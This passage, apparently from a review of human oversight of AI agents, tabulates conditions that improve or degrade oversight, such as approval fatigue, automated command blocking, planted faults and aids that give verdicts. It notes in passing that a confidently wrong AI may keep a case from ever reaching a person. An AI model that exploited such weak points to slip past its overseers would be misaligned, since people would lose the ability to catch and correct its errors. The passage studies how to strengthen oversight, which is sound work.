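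### When assistance helps and when it harms

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. In the table, "tested live" means people judged an agent's actions during a real or simulated run. "Tested elsewhere" covers studies of other jobs and studies in which people judged work at their own pace.

| Condition | Effect on oversight | Evidence |
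|---|---|---|
| An automated check can block commands without asking the user | Improves it, since the check stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did | Tested live |
| The system asks for approval dozens of times in a session | Degrades it | Tested live |
| An AI passes on the cases it doubts, and its doubts match its errors | Improves it slightly | Tested elsewhere |
| An AI is confident when it is wrong | Degrades it, because the case may never reach a person | Tested elsewhere |
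| An aid shows evidence without a verdict | Improves it for less practised people | Tested elsewhere |
| An aid supplies an answer or a verdict with reasons | Degrades it when the AI is wrong | Tested elsewhere |
| Several people judge the same case separately | Improves it, at a high cost in labour | Tested elsewhere |
| Overseers take a break every 20 minutes | Reduces distress, with no measured gain in detection | Tested elsewhere |
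| An employer plants many realistic faults | Shows who is checking, but may not help them find real faults | Tested elsewhere |
| People review plans and irreversible actions closely and skip routine ones | Should improve it if the plan settles the important choices | Only proposed |
| The system shows less to a busy overseer | Could improve it, or hide a fault at the worst moment | Only proposed |
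| Friction applies to so few actions that users leave it on | Should improve it | Only proposed |
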